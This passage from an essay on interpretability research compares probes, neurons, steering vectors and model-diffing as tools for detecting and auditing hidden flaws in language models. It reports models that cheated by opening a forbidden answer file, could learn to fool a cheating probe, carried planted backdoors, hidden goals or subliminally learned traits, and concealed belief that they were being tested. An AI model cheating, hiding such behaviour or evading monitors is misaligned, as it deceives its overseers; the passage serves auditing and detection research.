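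The Sonnet result also shows why a task can be hard to interpret. The rate might have risen from 0% to 8% because subtracting the vector made the model less aware of the test, or because it made the model less careful in general. Nanda and colleagues call side effects of this kind a core difficulty. Researchers could subtract random vectors of the same size and see whether the rate rises as much. They could also check whether the model, when asked, still says it is being tested.

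Probes can also change behaviour by supplying part of the reward during training. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth describes an experiment by Goodfire, Cammarata's employer. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire then penalized a model when a probe detected cheating, and says this kind of training sharply reduces cheating.

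So a company closely associated with the return to neurons is also developing higher-level tools. Its experiment used models about 1/300 the size of the largest ones. A model trained against a probe could also learn to cheat in ways the probe can't detect. In the maths experiment, researchers can check for cheating without the probe by counting how often a model opens the file, but they couldn't do this for cheating that leaves no visible trace.

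### Problems nobody has listed

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the pragmatic approach appealing but "quietly broken". That approach judges work by a measure researchers have already chosen, whereas more ambitious research is a bet that understanding networks will eventually be useful in ways nobody can specify in advance.

Measuring progress by how well a team detects known problems creates a serious difficulty for anyone who wants interpretability to reveal unknown ones. If a team scores itself on detecting ten known kinds of deception, finding an eleventh won't improve its score and could even lower it by taking time away from the other ten.

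Nanda and colleagues accept part of this. They warn that a lie detector could do very well on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now", yet miss real deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how a task might differ from what they care about. They also think that a task can reward understanding, such as finding a goal that another team has hidden in a model, much like the exercise Amodei describes.

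Such an exercise can reward an auditor for finding something the auditor hadn't thought to look for. But the team that hid the goal had to think of it first, so a method could be good at finding problems that researchers plant and poor at finding those that arise by accident. The exercise is still a much better test of discovery than a benchmark of known concepts, and it is a fair way to see what low-level methods can add.

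Another weakness of probes is that they need labelled examples. Suppose researchers want a model to infer people's professions from their biographies without using their gender, but every nurse in their data is a woman and every professor is a man. A probe trained on this data can't separate profession from gender. Someone with descriptions of the model's parts could remove the parts concerned with gender. However, deleting words such as "she" and "his" from the biographies might work just as well, so this advantage matters most when the unwanted concept is hard to remove from the text.

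### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could be useful for this sort of work without any further training or labelled examples.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model applies only in certain contexts. The neuron's activation can serve as a detector, and adding its output vector to the residual stream can steer the model. Either an AI agent or a simple search for similar text chose the neurons for a task, using the passages that most activate each neuron, automated descriptions, and the words its output vector promotes.

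Steering with an output vector makes sense only if adding the vector has a fairly consistent meaning. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

They then compared neurons with other tools, using models whose weights are public:

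| Use | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword search and similarity search | Neurons generally did better |
| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Neurons usually did worse |
| Steering | Trained methods | Neurons did about as well |

The neurons fall between keyword search and trained classifiers, which suggests they have a limited use when a company has no labelled examples of a new kind of harmful request. The company could start by monitoring neurons, which takes almost no extra computation because the model computes their activations anyway, and train a classifier once it had enough examples. A fair comparison should also include asking a language model to judge each request, which needs no labelled examples either but takes more computation.

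The steering result is more surprising because trained methods can adjust a direction to suit the task, while a neuron's output vector is fixed. But a trained steering method may still be far worse than a prompt, as in *AxBench*.

In both uses, low-level knowledge only gave the researchers another tool. They had already decided to detect harmful text or steer towards a particular behaviour, and they could have run the same experiments with a probe or a trained vector. The extra tool is useful if it saves time. According to the scaffold argument, knowing the parts can also lead to experiments nobody would otherwise have run, but these results don't test that claim.

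Neurons also helped Shone and Dunlap show how most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge.

### Auditing a finetuned model

If finetuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model, gives a model a hidden flaw, an auditor who has both versions can compare them. Shone and Dunlap studied models deliberately finetuned to have particular flaws. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model and found that neurons help an auditor discover the hidden behaviour. How much neurons add depends on what the auditor would have found with prompts alone, which differs for the three kinds of flaw they studied.

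A backdoor is the hardest kind of behaviour to find with prompts, because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. If the trigger is one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 different tokens has a 2% chance of including it. A two-token trigger has 2.5 billion possibilities. Unless the auditor can guess the trigger, the model will probably seem safe.

An auditor can compare neurons without knowing the trigger. In the earlier example of a model that writes insecure code when a prompt mentions one company, suppose the neurons that have changed most include several that respond to the company's name and several that affect code. The auditor would then ask the model to write code for that company and check it for security flaws. The evidence of bad behaviour would come from an ordinary prompt, but without the low-level comparison, the auditor would have had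 no reason to try it.

Prompts alone will usually be enough to find emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. If the model gives a harmful answer to 5% of ordinary questions, an auditor who asks 60 questions has a 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95% chance of seeing at least one. Examining the neurons would therefore be more useful for explaining what the harmful answers have in common than for finding them.

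Both levels can help with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. For example, a model might learn to prefer owls from lists of numbers written by a model that likes owls. Reading the numbers won't help an auditor, but asking the trained model for its favourite animal might reveal the preference immediately. The auditor would first have to think of asking about animals, and could get the idea from seeing that a group of neurons related to birds had changed.

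However, the benefit may come from comparing two versions of the model rather than from using neurons to do it. An auditor can also run both versions on the same text and subtract one residual stream from the other. This difference can reveal the subject of the finetuning, even on the first few tokens of random web text. A good test would be to give three groups of auditors the same models and the same amount of time. One group would get descriptions of the changed neurons, another the differences between the residual streams, and the third only prompts. If the group with the neuron descriptions found the most backdoors, that would be good evidence that low-level knowledge made the difference.

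Another competing method describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true.

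AI agents that used these descriptions did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to its training data. The method also helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. This higher-level tool doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, so neurons aren't the only way to look for problems nobody has listed.

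Neurons do have an advantage when many models share an origin. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so descriptions written for the original model should often still apply to its finetuned versions, and researchers could reuse them in many audits. But comparing a finetuned model with its original can't reveal a flaw the original already had. The comparison may also work less well on a commercial model, whose later training changes many kinds of behaviour at once, than on a model finetuned to have a single flaw.
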